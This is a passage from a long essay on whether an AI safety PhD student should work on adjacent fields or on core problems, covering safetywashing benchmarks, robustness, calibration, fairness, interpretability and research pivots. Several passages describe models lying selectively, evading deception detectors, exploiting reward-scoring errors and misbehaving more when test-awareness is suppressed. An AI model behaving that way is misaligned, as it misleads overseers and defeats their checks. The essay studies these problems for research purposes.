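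An adjacent thesis can also help the field more than it helps the student who writes it. She might never do core research but become a professor who supervises it, or a reviewer who can tell a good deception paper from a bad one. Hanna's choice would be easier if her adviser had once been a worried student who ended up in calibration. How much this matters depends on whether the core problems need many competent researchers or a few exceptional ones. People in the debate about academia disagreed about this too. One participant thought that universities can make progress even with many mediocre people, while the safety community's best results came from a few very talented ones. Another expected the breakthroughs to come from a single person or a tight-knit group, in which case more advisers and reviewers would help much less.

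## What the adjacent fields have contributed

Supporters and critics of adjacent topics disagree partly about what these fields have achieved so far. If research on robustness, fairness, uncertainty or interpretability has already made a catastrophe less likely, a student who joins one of these fields has some reason to expect that her thesis will help too. Researchers can't measure that effect directly, because a success would be a disaster that never happened, but they can check whether better scores on safety tests reflect more than general progress in AI, and whether developers, auditors and lawmakers have used what these fields produced.

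### Separating safety from capability

Suppose Hanna publishes a calibration method and language models become better calibrated over the next three years. Developers will also have trained more capable models by then, and those might have been better calibrated even without her work. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) looked for this problem across a wide range of safety benchmarks. They extended Scholl's term "safetywashing" to tests whose scores largely track general capability.

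They started by giving each model a single capability score. They took 26 chat models, which are language models tuned for conversation or for following instructions, and collected their results on twelve ordinary benchmarks of reasoning, mathematics, general knowledge and so on. They rescaled each benchmark so that its average was 0 and its variance 1, which stops a test with widely spread scores from dominating the others. Principal component analysis then gave them the weighted sum of the twelve results that separates the models most:

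$$\text{capability}_i = \sum_{j=1}^{12} w_j B_{ij}$$

Here $B_{ij}$ is model $i$'s rescaled result on benchmark $j$, and $w_j$ is the weight on that benchmark. This one number captured 70.8% of the variation in the results, because a model that did well on one benchmark usually did well on the rest.

They then compared the models' ranking on capability with their ranking on each safety benchmark, using Spearman's rank correlation. If $d$ is the difference between a model's two ranks, and there are $n$ models without ties, the correlation is

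$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety, four of them differ by one place between the two rankings. That makes $\sum d^2$ equal to 4 and the correlation $1 - 24/120 = 0.8$, or 80%. Identical rankings would give 100% and reversed rankings −100%.

Ren and colleagues count anything below 40% as a low correlation. Their capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, and the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at 81.5%. A safety benchmark that correlates that strongly with capability is hard to distinguish from another capability benchmark. For image models, they measured capability by accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs. They studied robustness in 63 models trained to withstand attacks and calibration in 44 standard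 models.

### Results for each field

The table gives the main figures. Higher scores always mean safer, so a negative correlation means that more capable models did worse.

| Supposed subject of the test | Benchmark or measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment with human preferences | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| | Chatbot Arena | 62.1% |
| Bias | BBQ, ambiguous questions | −37.3% |
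| | CrowS-Pairs | 28.5% |
| | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| | BBQ, unambiguous questions | 76.8% |
| Robustness of language models | ANLI (questions chosen to fool older models) | 81.5% |
| | AdvGLUE (reworded or misspelt questions) | 65.5% |
| | Three jailbreak tests | −28.4% to −42.8% |
| Robustness of image models | ImageNet-A (naturally difficult photographs) | 97.9% |
| | Deliberately altered photographs | −41.8% |
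| Calibration of language models | Root-mean-square calibration error | 20.1% |
| | Brier score | 95.5% |
| Scalable oversight | GPQA | 77.7% |
| | QuALITY | 88.8% |

The figures for preference alignment are the easiest to explain, because people like clever, correct answers. On Chatbot Arena, people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. On MT-Bench, a language model grades answers in 80 longer exchanges roughly as people would. A developer can therefore score higher on either by training a cleverer model. Ren and colleagues conclude that these tests would let a company present ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety.

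Around half of the benchmarks in the study correlated closely with capability, and benchmarks within the same adjacent field could differ in this respect. A student working on either ImageNet-A or deliberately altered images would have been studying "robustness", but more accurate image models did better on ImageNet-A and tended to be slightly worse at resisting alterations. Hendrycks, who had the idea for the study, was also the first author of ImageNet-A and of ETHICS, a test of moral judgement that had an 82.2% correlation with capability, so the method didn't especially favour his own earlier work.

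The two benchmarks for scalable oversight did worse than most of the adjacent ones, which counts against the view that work on core problems is automatically more useful. But oversight researchers use GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, mainly to study whether a person can get true answers out of a model that knows more than they do, rather than to make the model answer more questions correctly. The high correlation is a good reason not to report a GPQA score as progress on oversight, but it is poor evidence that oversight research is useless.

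### Limits of the method

A low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good, as Ren and colleagues point out. A benchmark that scored models at random would easily pass the 40% threshold.

The threshold is also more precise than the data can support. With 26 models, two unrelated rankings will show a correlation stronger than about 39%, in either direction, one time in twenty. The 33.2% correlation for Discrim-Eval, which tests for discrimination in decisions such as loan approvals, is therefore compatible with both no relationship and a correlation above 60%. Several of the models also came from the same families, so there were fewer than 26 independent cases.

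A reader of *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, the researchers' post summarising their paper, argued that capability and safety could rise together even if capability did nothing for safety, because newer models tend to be more capable and their developers have also had more safety research to draw on. The reader added that someone could deliberately lower a benchmark's correlation with capability by including more models with special safety training. A co-author, posting as adamk, agreed that the correlations don't show causation and said they might not hold for later models. He still thought they were a practical place to start when deciding which problems bigger models won't solve.

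A student can't tell from a high correlation between capability and safety whether a safety field was unnecessary or has already succeeded. Suppose robustness researchers invented an excellent defence and every developer adopted it in each new model. Newer models would then be both more capable and more robust, so the correlation would rise, and the field's greatest success would look like a by-product of scale. Ren and colleagues would welcome the higher correlation, since they want techniques that make safety improve along with capability.

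Another commenter, nostalgebraist, pointed out that a correlation doesn't show how much scores change. If the best and worst models differ by only one point on a safety test, nobody can use that test to advertise a new model, even when the rankings match perfectly. The co-author more or less accepted this too.

The correlations also change over time. According to the post, scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, correlated less with scale among weaker models than they did later. A student choosing a topic for 2032 would want to know the correlation among future models, which can't be measured yet.

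### Newer models

Related work by several groups since then supports the general warning better than the particular numbers. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks to see whether tests of the same thing rank models in the same order. Capability tests mostly did, but safety tests often didn't, and some pairs that supposedly measured bias, or refusal of harmful requests, had correlations near or below zero. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly related to capability than to other tests with the same label. The results were similar for models released before and after October 2024, so the problem isn't limited to old models.

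A word like "bias" may cover several things that needn't go together, so they don't conclude that the safety tests are badly made. But they also found that a test's format was a better predictor than its subject of which other tests it resembled. For example, tests in which a language model grades written answers tended to agree with one another regardless of what they were meant to measure. A new defence that does well on several such tests may therefore have scored well with the same kind of grader several times.

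*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), a study of harmful behaviour in models trained by reward, reuses the 2024 data to compare some of the benchmarks that had seemed safe from safetywashing. Apart from the three jailbreak tests, many of these benchmarks were barely related to one another. A model's rank on calibration is therefore a poor guide to its rank on sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, even though both benchmarks measure something distinct from capability.

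Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, give the clearest warning about small samples. They tested agents, which are models that act through software tools, using up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. One measure was how often a model recognised harmless behaviour in a record of an agent's actions. Its correlation with MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was 0.85 among the first nine models but 0.16 among twenty. The measure would have failed the 40% standard badly with nine models and passed it comfortably with twenty.

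Wang and colleagues also found that a policy of calling every record unsafe scored 0.690 on the same benchmark's main measure, higher than five of the 21 real models, all of which had at least some ability to tell safe from unsafe. They describe their whole analysis as exploratory, and they ran each model only once per test. Still, a student who beats the published score on a benchmark like this hasn't necessarily made anything safer.

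Some newer results suggest that safety is distinct from general capability. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models will use dangerous capabilities when given the chance, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general capability. It measured capability with Chatbot Arena, which the 2024 study had treated as a test of alignment. Wang and colleagues compared models with similar knowledge scores and found substantial differences in safety between developers. They had only a few models from each company and make no causal claim, but their results are consistent with something other than scale affecting safety.

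### Robustness, from pictures to chatbots

Robustness researchers have spent more than a decade trying to protect models from small alterations to images, with limited success. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) described a field in which attacks flourished, defences progressed slowly, and other researchers soon showed that most proposed defences had been tested incorrectly or incompletely. A student in those years could publish a defence, have it cited, and learn a few months later that it had never worked.

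Attention has since moved to language models, where researchers try to stop users from getting harmful help and outsiders from hijacking agents. In a 2025 position paper, Rando, Zhang and colleagues, including Nicholas Carlini, who also worked on *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, argue that this shift has made matters worse. In the version published at ICML in 2026, *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, they write that even the small-alteration problem for images remains largely unsolved. They warn that another decade of work may produce little of value.

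Defences are harder to evaluate for language models than for image classifiers. Everybody agreed on what counted as a mistake with images, but there is no formal definition of a harmful answer. Attackers who could once shift each colour value by up to 8 steps may now write anything, and in some versions of the problem they can also modify the model. Computers found the worst attacks on image classifiers more reliably than people did, but people are still better at attacking language models, so a researcher can't test her defence just by running a standard attack overnight.

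Testing is also harder. Researchers commonly use another language model to judge whether an answer was harmful, and Rando and colleagues note that these judges make mistakes and can be fooled. A defence that relies on a filter similar to the judge may get a nearly perfect score while failing wherever the judge fails. A defence can also look safe because it refuses every request. Companies often change their models without notice, so two groups that test the same chatbot a month apart may be testing different systems. These problems remove much of the appeal that robustness had for students who needed clear results.

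Rando and colleagues discuss the opposing views fairly. One is that the problems look harder because researchers have moved from toy versions to real security. Another is that newer models are demonstrably harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be generally true, but they distinguish between stopping typical attacks and stopping the best one. A low average success rate is little reassurance if one attack in ten thousand yields working instructions for a weapon.

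A third view, which some companies now act on, is that imperfect defences may be good enough in layers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) describes a safeguard from Anthropic that combines several classifiers, including probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Anthropic paid for attempts to break it, and the British and American governments' AI institutes and Gleave's FAR.AI also tested versions of it. Anthropic staff monitored the classifiers on real traffic as well. So work that grew out of adversarial robustness research now helps safeguard a widely used model. Rando and colleagues agree that layered systems have clearly protected users, but worry that outsiders can't test them rigorously because they are so complicated and secret.

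These safeguards mostly address misuse. They make it harder for a person to get help with, for example, a biological weapon, which could cause a catastrophe. They do little about a model that pursues its own aims, and a company could have excellent jailbreak protection on a model that was deceiving it.

The field's more useful contribution to the core problems may be its researchers' long experience of fooling themselves. Some researchers now hope to find patterns in a model's internal activity that reveal bad behaviour before it happens. Rando and colleagues point out that similar methods once seemed able to detect altered images, until somebody designed new attacks to evade the detectors. Hanna's deception detector could fail in the same way. If she had spent a year in a good robustness group, she would probably ask early on what a model trained to get past her detector might do, and she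 would know not to trust her first answer.

### Uncertainty and the model that misleads on purpose

To see what expected calibration error does and doesn't capture, suppose a model answers 100 questions. It is 90% confident in 60 of its answers and gets 45 of them right, which is 75%. It is 60% confident in the other 40 and gets 24 right, which is exactly 60%. The error is

$$\frac{60}{100}\,|0.75-0.90| + \frac{40}{100}\,|0.60-0.60| = 0.09.$$

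The model is well calibrated except when it reports high confidence, where it is overconfident. Replacing its 90% reports with 75% would bring the calibration error on these questions to zero without changing any answers.

This is why calibration can improve separately from capability, but only if researchers choose a suitable measure. The Brier score averages the squared difference between a model's confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The model above scores 0.222 on the two-outcome form, where lower is better, and only 0.0135 of that comes from poor calibration. The rest reflects how often the model was wrong or unsure, so perfect calibration would still leave the score at 0.2085.

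A more capable model might give 100% confidence on all 100 questions and get 90 right. Its calibration error is 0.10, slightly worse than the other model's, but its Brier score is also 0.10, less than half the other model's. Anyone who compared the two by Brier score would conclude that the more overconfident model was better calibrated. This accounts for the 95.5% correlation in the table. Ren and colleagues think the Brier score may still be useful for comparing calibration methods on a single model, where accuracy stays roughly the same.

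They also found that chat models had a calibration error 11.5% higher, on average, than their base models. Together with the low correlation, this suggests that the overconfidence Hanna wants to study in her calibration thesis won't disappear simply because models grow.

Calibration would do little, however, about a model that misleads people on purpose. A model that gives 1,000 answers at 99% confidence and gets ten wrong is perfectly calibrated, whichever ten they are. A deceptive model could therefore answer 990 unimportant questions honestly and lie on the ten where lying would help it. An overseer who trusted the 99% would be right on average but misled on the questions that mattered. To catch the lies, she would need some evidence of what the model believes.

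Calibration may be more helpful in the monitor than in the model being monitored. Suppose a monitor gives each of 1,000 actions a 5% chance of being deceptive. If it is well calibrated, about 50 of them will be deceptive, and the people in charge can decide whether to check all 1,000. But the monitor has the same weakness as Hanna's proposed detector, because it may be well calibrated on models that researchers trained to deceive but not on others.

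Sycophancy is closer to the worry about deception than the other measures in the 2024 study. Its correlation with capability was −66.8%, so more capable models tended to repeat a user's opinion back to her more. A student with Hanna's training could reasonably study when a model's stated confidence shifts to suit the user, which is at least a case where the model's output differs from what it would otherwise have been.

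### Fairness in audits and law

Fairness researchers have the best evidence that their work changes what companies do. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial systems that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. The systems misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. When Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), all three companies had released new versions, and the error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Two companies that weren't in the first audit had error rates of 22.5% and 31.4% for that group, which suggests that the publicity mattered.

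Legislators have adopted some of the field's methods too. Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law that requires employers who use certain automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit and publish a summary. Auditors compare how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups, much like the comparison of loan approvals described earlier. Critch hoped research would lead to regulation in roughly this way.

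*Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, reports that a search of 391 employers' websites found only 18 of these audits. The law gives employers so much room to decide that it doesn't apply to them that the researchers couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking it. A rule about extinction risk might have the same problem if it let AI companies decide whether it covered their models.

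The record on benchmarks is mixed. Three of the bias tests in the 2024 study had little relation to capability, so it isn't obvious that larger models alone would have fixed the problem. But developers don't always report the right tests. BBQ includes ambiguous questions, where the correct answer is that it's impossible to tell which person fits a stereotype, and unambiguous ones, which its creators included mainly as a contrast. Ren and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind for presenting results on the unambiguous questions as evidence of safety, even though those results have a 76.8% correlation with capability. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result in recent commercial releases, and that it resembles tests of reasoning more than other tests of bias.

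Fairness research has made some products less discriminatory, which is a good reason to do it, but this doesn't show that it has made a catastrophe less likely. The indirect effects that Critch hoped for are hard to trace to particular papers. A hiring audit also depends on counting who got an interview, and a model's hidden aims can't be counted that way.

Fairness research may have helped in a way that Critch didn't emphasise. Some years ago, fairness researchers started asking whether their own benchmarks measured what they were supposed to. Desai and colleagues build on that criticism, including a 2021 inventory of pitfalls in fairness datasets, and scrutinise safety tests in general in the same way. People who want to measure deception will need to question their tests too, since they are also trying to quantify a term that different researchers use differently.

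### Interpretability tools under test

Ren and colleagues left interpretability out because it had no well-established benchmarks, so its usefulness has to be judged from attempts to use it. One of the most popular tools in recent years has been the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of a few components chosen from many thousands. Researchers hope that each component will represent something a person can recognise. They had mostly judged the tool by the usual measures of how accurately it reconstructs the activity and how simple the reconstruction is.

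*Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders On Downstream Tasks* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team used the components found by sparse autoencoders to detect harmful intent in users' messages, including messages unlike those in the training data. A plain probe on the model's raw activations did better, particularly on the unfamiliar messages. The team decided to give fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, but still thought they could be useful for exploring a model when researchers don't know what to look for.

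This case is sobering for a student because many papers had improved sparse autoencoders by the accepted measures, but those measures poorly predicted whether the tool helped with a safety task. It gives critics of adjacent topics a strong example of researchers optimising what they can publish. But the simple method that outperformed sparse autoencoders also came from interpretability research, and Hanna proposes to use it in her deception thesis. Anthropic's 2026 safeguard also uses it, and Cunningham and colleagues list probe development as one of the main strands of that work.

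Interpretability has also helped people look for hidden aims in models. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) trained a model to exploit errors in the systems that score its answers. Four teams who hadn't been told this then tried to work out what was wrong with the model. Three succeeded, and the one that failed had no access to the model's internals or its training data. Sparse autoencoders were among the tools that helped, but the successful teams could also search the training data, so the result doesn't show how far interpretability would have got them alone. The teams also knew that there was something to find.

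Anthropic later used such tools on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it. For the model's system card, published in September 2025, its researchers looked for internal activity associated with the model recognising that it was being tested. When they suppressed this activity, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common, so behavioural tests alone would have made the model look somewhat safer than it was. The finding is small, but it bears directly on a core safety problem, and no calibration score or fairness audit would have revealed it.

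### A verdict on each field

Robustness research has contributed the most to protection against misuse, and its researchers understand better than most how a defence can appear to work when it doesn't. The field's central problem is still unsolved after more than a decade. It would now be hard to justify a thesis on small alterations to images on grounds of catastrophic risk, and much easier to justify one on testing monitors against a model that tries to evade them.

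Interpretability has the strongest claim to have helped with the core problems. The evidence is easy to overstate because it comes from a handful of audits, mostly by a company examining its own models. For a student in this field, its relevance is less of a concern than whether her tool beats a simple probe at a task auditors need to do.

Uncertainty research has produced good measures of a problem that making models larger doesn't reliably fix. It makes systems more useful to people who rely on them in good faith, and might one day make monitors more useful too. It has so far contributed almost nothing to defending against deception, and a few more years of better calibration scores wouldn't change that, because calibration doesn't measure whether a model is deceptive.

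Fairness research has changed company behaviour and the law more than the other adjacent fields have, but it has the weakest demonstrated connection to catastrophic risk. Concern about discrimination is reason enough to work on it. A student who chose it to prevent extinction, however, would be relying on a long chain of political effects that nobody has yet observed in full.

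## Do people move to core problems later, and at what cost?

An adjacent thesis works as a hedge only if the student can move to core problems later and does so. Otherwise she has a tolerable career, but not the one she was trying to keep open. Studies of millions of papers suggest that changing subject usually sets researchers back somewhat. Most of these studies measure much bigger changes than Hanna's would be, though, and hardly anyone has tracked where students from adjacent topics ended up.

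### The pivot penalty

The largest study is *The pivot penalty in research*, which Hill and colleagues published in Nature in 2025. They measured how far each of 25.8 million papers from 1970 to 2015 moved from its author's earlier work, which they call a pivot. A paper was a hit if its citations put it in the top 5% for its field and year. Of the papers with the smallest pivots, 7.4% were hits, compared with 2.2% of those with the largest. At those rates, a researcher who wrote ten papers would have a 54% chance of at least one hit if all ten were close to her earlier work, and a 20% chance if all ten were far from it.

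People who change subject may differ from people who don't. Some, for instance, may have been doing badly in their old subject. Hill and colleagues therefore also compared papers by the same researcher, and found a smaller effect. Physics World's *Thinking of switching research fields?* reports that, on this comparison, papers with small pivots were 2.1% more likely to be hits and papers with large pivots 1.8% less likely. If these are percentage points, as seems likely, the gap between small and large pivots falls by a quarter, from 5.2 points to 3.9. This comparison controls for lasting differences in ability but not for timing, since a researcher may change subject in the same year her ideas run out.

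The pandemic gives a better test, because in 2020 many scientists changed subject for a reason unrelated to how their old work was going. Hill and colleagues compared 83,000 COVID-19 papers with 2.63 million other papers from that year. The COVID papers had more impact than average, but their impact was lower the further the scientists had moved from their earlier research. Something similar could happen in AI safety while the field is growing quickly. Hanna's first paper on deception might get more attention than her last one on calibration because more people want to read about deception. It might still get less than a comparable paper by someone who had studied deception for years.

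Preprints with the largest pivots were also 35% less likely to reach publication. The penalty for pivoting was already present early in careers and was slightly larger later. This is a weak argument for moving sooner, because the difference is small. A student who waits until after her PhD will probably face a slightly larger penalty, but she can still move.

The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, published only one evaluation of an earlier version of the study, so the criticisms below come from a single reviewer (Kao and Reinstein, 2025, *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*). *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025) praises the data and the breadth of the method. But the evaluator thought the study said too little about the benefits of pivoting, and that the timing of rewards or changes in what journals prefer might explain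 some of the penalty. The evaluator also questioned measuring pivots by journals instead of fields.

Dashun Wang, who led the study with Benjamin Jones, gave the point about timing some support when he told Physics World that changing direction appears to hurt researchers "at least initially". That leaves open how long the harm lasts. The point about benefits matters more for a student who wants to reduce catastrophic risk. If a company used Hanna's deception paper to catch a model with hidden aims, the paper would have been worth writing even if few people cited it. Having few citations could hurt her chances of a job, but it wouldn't show that the move was a mistake.

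### Would Hanna's move count as a pivot?

Hill and colleagues measure a pivot by the venues a paper cites, meaning the journals and conferences where its references appeared. Let $a_i$ be the share of the author's past references that went to venue $i$, and $b_i$ the share in the new paper. The size of the pivot is one minus the cosine similarity of the two lists:

$$\text{pivot} = 1 - \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

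The measure is 0 if the new paper cites the same venues as before in the same proportions, and 1 if it cites none of them.

Suppose a researcher's past references were divided among four venues in shares of 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0, and those of her new paper in shares of 0.5, 0.2, 0 and 0.3. The products of the paired shares add up to 0.25 + 0.06 = 0.31. The squares in each list add up to 0.38, so the denominator is also 0.38. The similarity is 0.31/0.38, or about 0.82, and the pivot is about 0.18. This is small, even though she now takes 30% of her references from a venue she had never cited and has dropped another.

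The pivot measure can miss a move from calibration to deception because papers on both topics can cite the same conferences. Suppose that, for either topic, 50% of Hanna's references are to NeurIPS, 30% to ICML and 20% to ICLR. Her pivot is then zero, even if the two reading lists have no papers in common. Now suppose she stays with calibration but applies her method to chest X-rays, so that 60% of her references are to a medical journal and the conferences get 20%, 10% and 10%. Her pivot is then about 0.62, which counts as a drastic change of direction even though she is using the same method.

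So the 25.8 million papers provide little evidence about moves within machine learning. The measure might pick up part of Hanna's move if her deception papers cited specialist workshops or a different mix of conferences, but it would miss most of what she had to learn.

*Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* (Zeng, Shen and colleagues, 2018) uses a finer measure. It links a scientist's papers when they share references, and counts each major cluster of linked papers as a topic. Hanna's calibration papers would be closely linked through the earlier calibration papers they all cite, while her deception papers would mostly cite other work and form their own cluster, so this method could detect her move. Researchers wouldn't need to agree on which topics are core, at least until they had to label the clusters. They could apply the method to people who publish at the three main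 conferences and see whether those who change clusters lose citations. Such a study would be much closer to Hanna's situation than anything in the 2025 study.

Until someone does this, the reasons for the penalty are probably a better guide than its average size. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (Xiang, David and colleagues, 2026) summarizes work by Hill and colleagues, who found support for the idea that researchers leave behind expertise, reputation and contacts in their old community. Hanna would leave behind less than a physicist who takes up biology. She would use the same programming tools and go to the same conferences, and some of the same people would review her papers. But she would lose her sense of which ideas tend to work, and much of her adviser's help. Her penalty is likely to be nearer the small end, but this is an inference and nobody has measured it.

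### Changing subject early

Xiang and colleagues studied how changing fields at the start of a research career affects admission to a PhD. They analysed all 171,347 applications to PhD programmes at one large American research university from 2013 to 2023, and estimated the size of each applicant's pivot, meaning how different their previous degree was from the one they applied for. Of these applications, 38.5% were for a different subject area. After allowing for grades, test scores, recommenders and other differences, they found the average pivot lowered the chance of admission by 0.8 percentage points, from a baseline of 15%. A drop of 0.06 points in an applicant's undergraduate grade average would have lowered it by about as much.

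Pivoters who enrolled also took longer to finish. At any given time, the average pivoter still enrolled was 10.7% less likely to be about to graduate than a student who hadn't changed subject. Since most students finish within the same few years, this is probably a delay of months rather than years. Pivoters published about as much as other students, and their papers got about as many citations. They also weren't more likely to produce exceptional work.

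These costs are modest, even though they are for bigger moves than Hanna's. A typical small pivot in the study was from electrical engineering to theoretical computer science. A student who switched machine-learning topics within the same department wouldn't have counted as a pivoter.

Several studies follow scientists over longer periods, and their results look contradictory at first. *What's the best way to change research fields?*, in which three scientists give advice, describes a 2025 study of 1.4 million scientists. The article reports that people who changed topics introduced more novel ideas but got fewer citations at every career stage. Those who changed too often early in their careers also published less, while researchers benefited from changing later. Physics Today's *The impact of switching research fields* describes more encouraging work by Tao Jia and colleagues and presents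 it as reassuring for early-career researchers considering a new direction.

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as success. *The Longevity of Innovation* (2026) compares specialists with generalists, who explore more fields, and measures how disruptive their papers are, roughly whether later researchers cite them instead of the work they built on. Late in their careers, generalists were about as likely to write highly disruptive papers as specialists were early in theirs. But specialists quickly increased their output in their early years, while generalists published less, at a fairly steady rate. A generalist may therefore do better work over a lifetime and still look worse when she applies for her first job. The study covers 87,419 scientists whose careers lasted at least 40 years, so it leaves out anyone who had to leave research because they explored widely.

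In a 2025 paper summarised by the Institute for Future Initiatives at the University of Tokyo, Pauline Mattsson and Sotaro Shibayama found that scientists who explored different topics early on developed general creative skills, which still helped them more than ten years after they changed topic. This bears more directly on the argument for learning on an adjacent topic, and it supports the idea that skills carry over. It gives less support to spending five years on a single adjacent topic, because the benefit came from exploring. On this evidence, Hanna would be better off spending some of her PhD on deception than waiting until it was over.

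The benefits of moving away from an adviser's subject also seem to come slowly. *The independence paradox in scientific careers* (2024) divides former students' topics into their mentor's main topics, the mentor's secondary topics, and new ones. New topics brought the least impact in the first ten years and overtook the mentor's main topics only after about twenty. The exception was the most successful students in chemistry, neuroscience and physics, whose new topics earned them nearly as many citations early in their careers as their mentor's main topics did. They may have succeeded because they became independent early, or unusual ability may have let them become independent early. If Hanna's adviser never works on deception, it will be a new topic for her, and calibration will probably do more for her reputation for quite a while.

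Large or frequent changes of topic carry the worst penalties, and a hedger needs to make only one fairly small change, so a single move doesn't look ruinous. But the penalties come early, when she has few papers and needs a job, which gives her a reason to delay. Xiang and colleagues cite earlier research in which scientists avoided large pivots even when substantial grants were available for a particular topic. Hanna might not move even if the penalty were small and her values hadn't drifted.

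### The fellowship cohorts

The fellowships that paid for students' doctorates may be the best place to look for worried students who later moved to core problems. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2018) introduced seven students whom the grant-maker had chosen partly for their interest in the long-term effects of AI. Open Philanthropy added eight in 2019, ten in 2020, five in 2021 and eleven in 2022. The 2021 announcement gives the number as four but describes five people, and Good Ventures, the foundation that funds much of Open Philanthropy's giving, also says five.

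Each announcement has a short description of the fellows' work. One way to sort these descriptions is to call one core if it mentions getting AI to follow human values, preferences or intentions, or keeping it safe or supervising it as it outgrows human abilities. A description that mentions none of these is adjacent if it mentions robustness, reliability, safe operation, fairness, uncertainty or interpretability. The rest are other.

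| Class | Applicants | Fellows | Core | Adjacent | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | over 180 | 7 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| 2019 | over 175 | 8 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| 2020 | over 380 | 10 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 2021 | 397 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2022 | not given | 11 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| All | | 41 | 14 | 16 | 11 |

This rule defines core work broadly. It includes anyone who wanted systems to learn people's preferences, although Critch, for one, thinks such research does little to prevent a catastrophe. It also includes students who combined core and adjacent topics. A stricter reader could easily classify several people differently, but the overall result would be much the same. Even among students a funder chose for their interest in AI's long-term effects, more described an adjacent topic than a core one.

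The number of core descriptions rose from none in 2018 to eight of eleven in 2022. Each class is made up of different students, so the table doesn't show any student moving towards core problems. The funding also changed in 2022, when Open Philanthropy split the cost of five fellows with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI. All five are in the core column. Without them, the class has three core and three adjacent descriptions.

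Tracking the 16 students in the adjacent column would settle the matter. Open Philanthropy described the fellows only when it chose them, so we can't tell from its announcements how many later moved to core problems. Somebody could find out in a few days by reading the 16 students' recent papers and sorting them by the same rule.

The result would be more informative if few of the fellows had moved to core problems. Open Philanthropy said it would select for interest in research that makes a global catastrophe less likely, and in the four classes for which it gives figures, it chose 30 people from more than 1,100 applicants, or under 3%. The fellows had several years of funding, met one another once or twice a year, and were free to decide which research was most valuable. A typical robustness student might not move even if most of the fellows did. But if most of the fellows stayed where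 they were, it would be hard to believe that students with less money and less interest in the subject often move.

The Future of Life Institute runs the Vitalik Buterin PhD Fellowship for students who plan to work on what it calls AI existential safety. The institute's *Technical PhD Fellowships* lists 17 fellows from the classes of 2022 to 2026. Five of them were shared with Open Philanthropy, and the two programmes together have 53 different fellows. The Buterin fellowship's rules are stricter about the boundary between core and adjacent work. Interpretability counts only to the extent that it helps people judge whether a system could cause an existential catastrophe. Preventing racial bias in predictions of reoffending doesn't count unless it is part of a coherent plan for reducing existential risk.

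These students chose existential safety before they received the money, so most of them had no need to move to it later. The list gives a current job for only one, Zhijing Jin, now an assistant professor at the University of Toronto. It also gives eleven papers by her lab under the heading of AI safety. Their titles are about harmful requests, political bias, cooperation between language models and how models handle facts, among other things, and none mentions deception or oversight. Titles are weak evidence, and research on cooperation between models might well matter for catastrophic risk, so a funder would have to read the papers to know whether its fellows were still working on core problems.

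The fellowship's terms could also affect where people go next. The institute thinks joining a company that is racing to build very capable AI without pushing for strong regulation does harm, even if the job is on its safety team. It names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Under the current terms, a fellow who takes a job at such a company within two years of finishing must give half her pay to charity. A fellow who stays at a university may prefer it, or she may be avoiding a job on a company's safety team because she would have to give away half her salary.

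### From robustness to safety, and elsewhere

A few individual careers show how people can move to core problems later. We can't estimate from them how often this happens, because people who moved successfully are much easier to find than people who tried and failed.

Adam Gleave was in the fifth year of his PhD when Open Philanthropy described his research in 2022. He worked on robustness in systems that learn from rewards, and had shown that an opponent could make such a system lose by behaving in a seemingly random way. He was also studying how systems learn people's values, and whether systems that outperform people at one narrow task have similar weaknesses. He then ran FAR.AI, a safety organisation whose work included the same kind of testing. He was already working on both robustness and core problems during his PhD, but someone who saw only the word "robustness" in his thesis might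 have counted him as a hedger who later switched.

Dan Hendrycks is a similar case. In 2020, as a second-year student, he was working to make models robust to unfamiliar situations and designing tests of how well they matched human values. Open Philanthropy presented both as parts of an effort to work out what safe AI requires. Within two years he had written two long agendas for safety research, and in 2022 he co-founded the non-profit Center for AI Safety. His robustness papers were part of a plan he had made early in his PhD.

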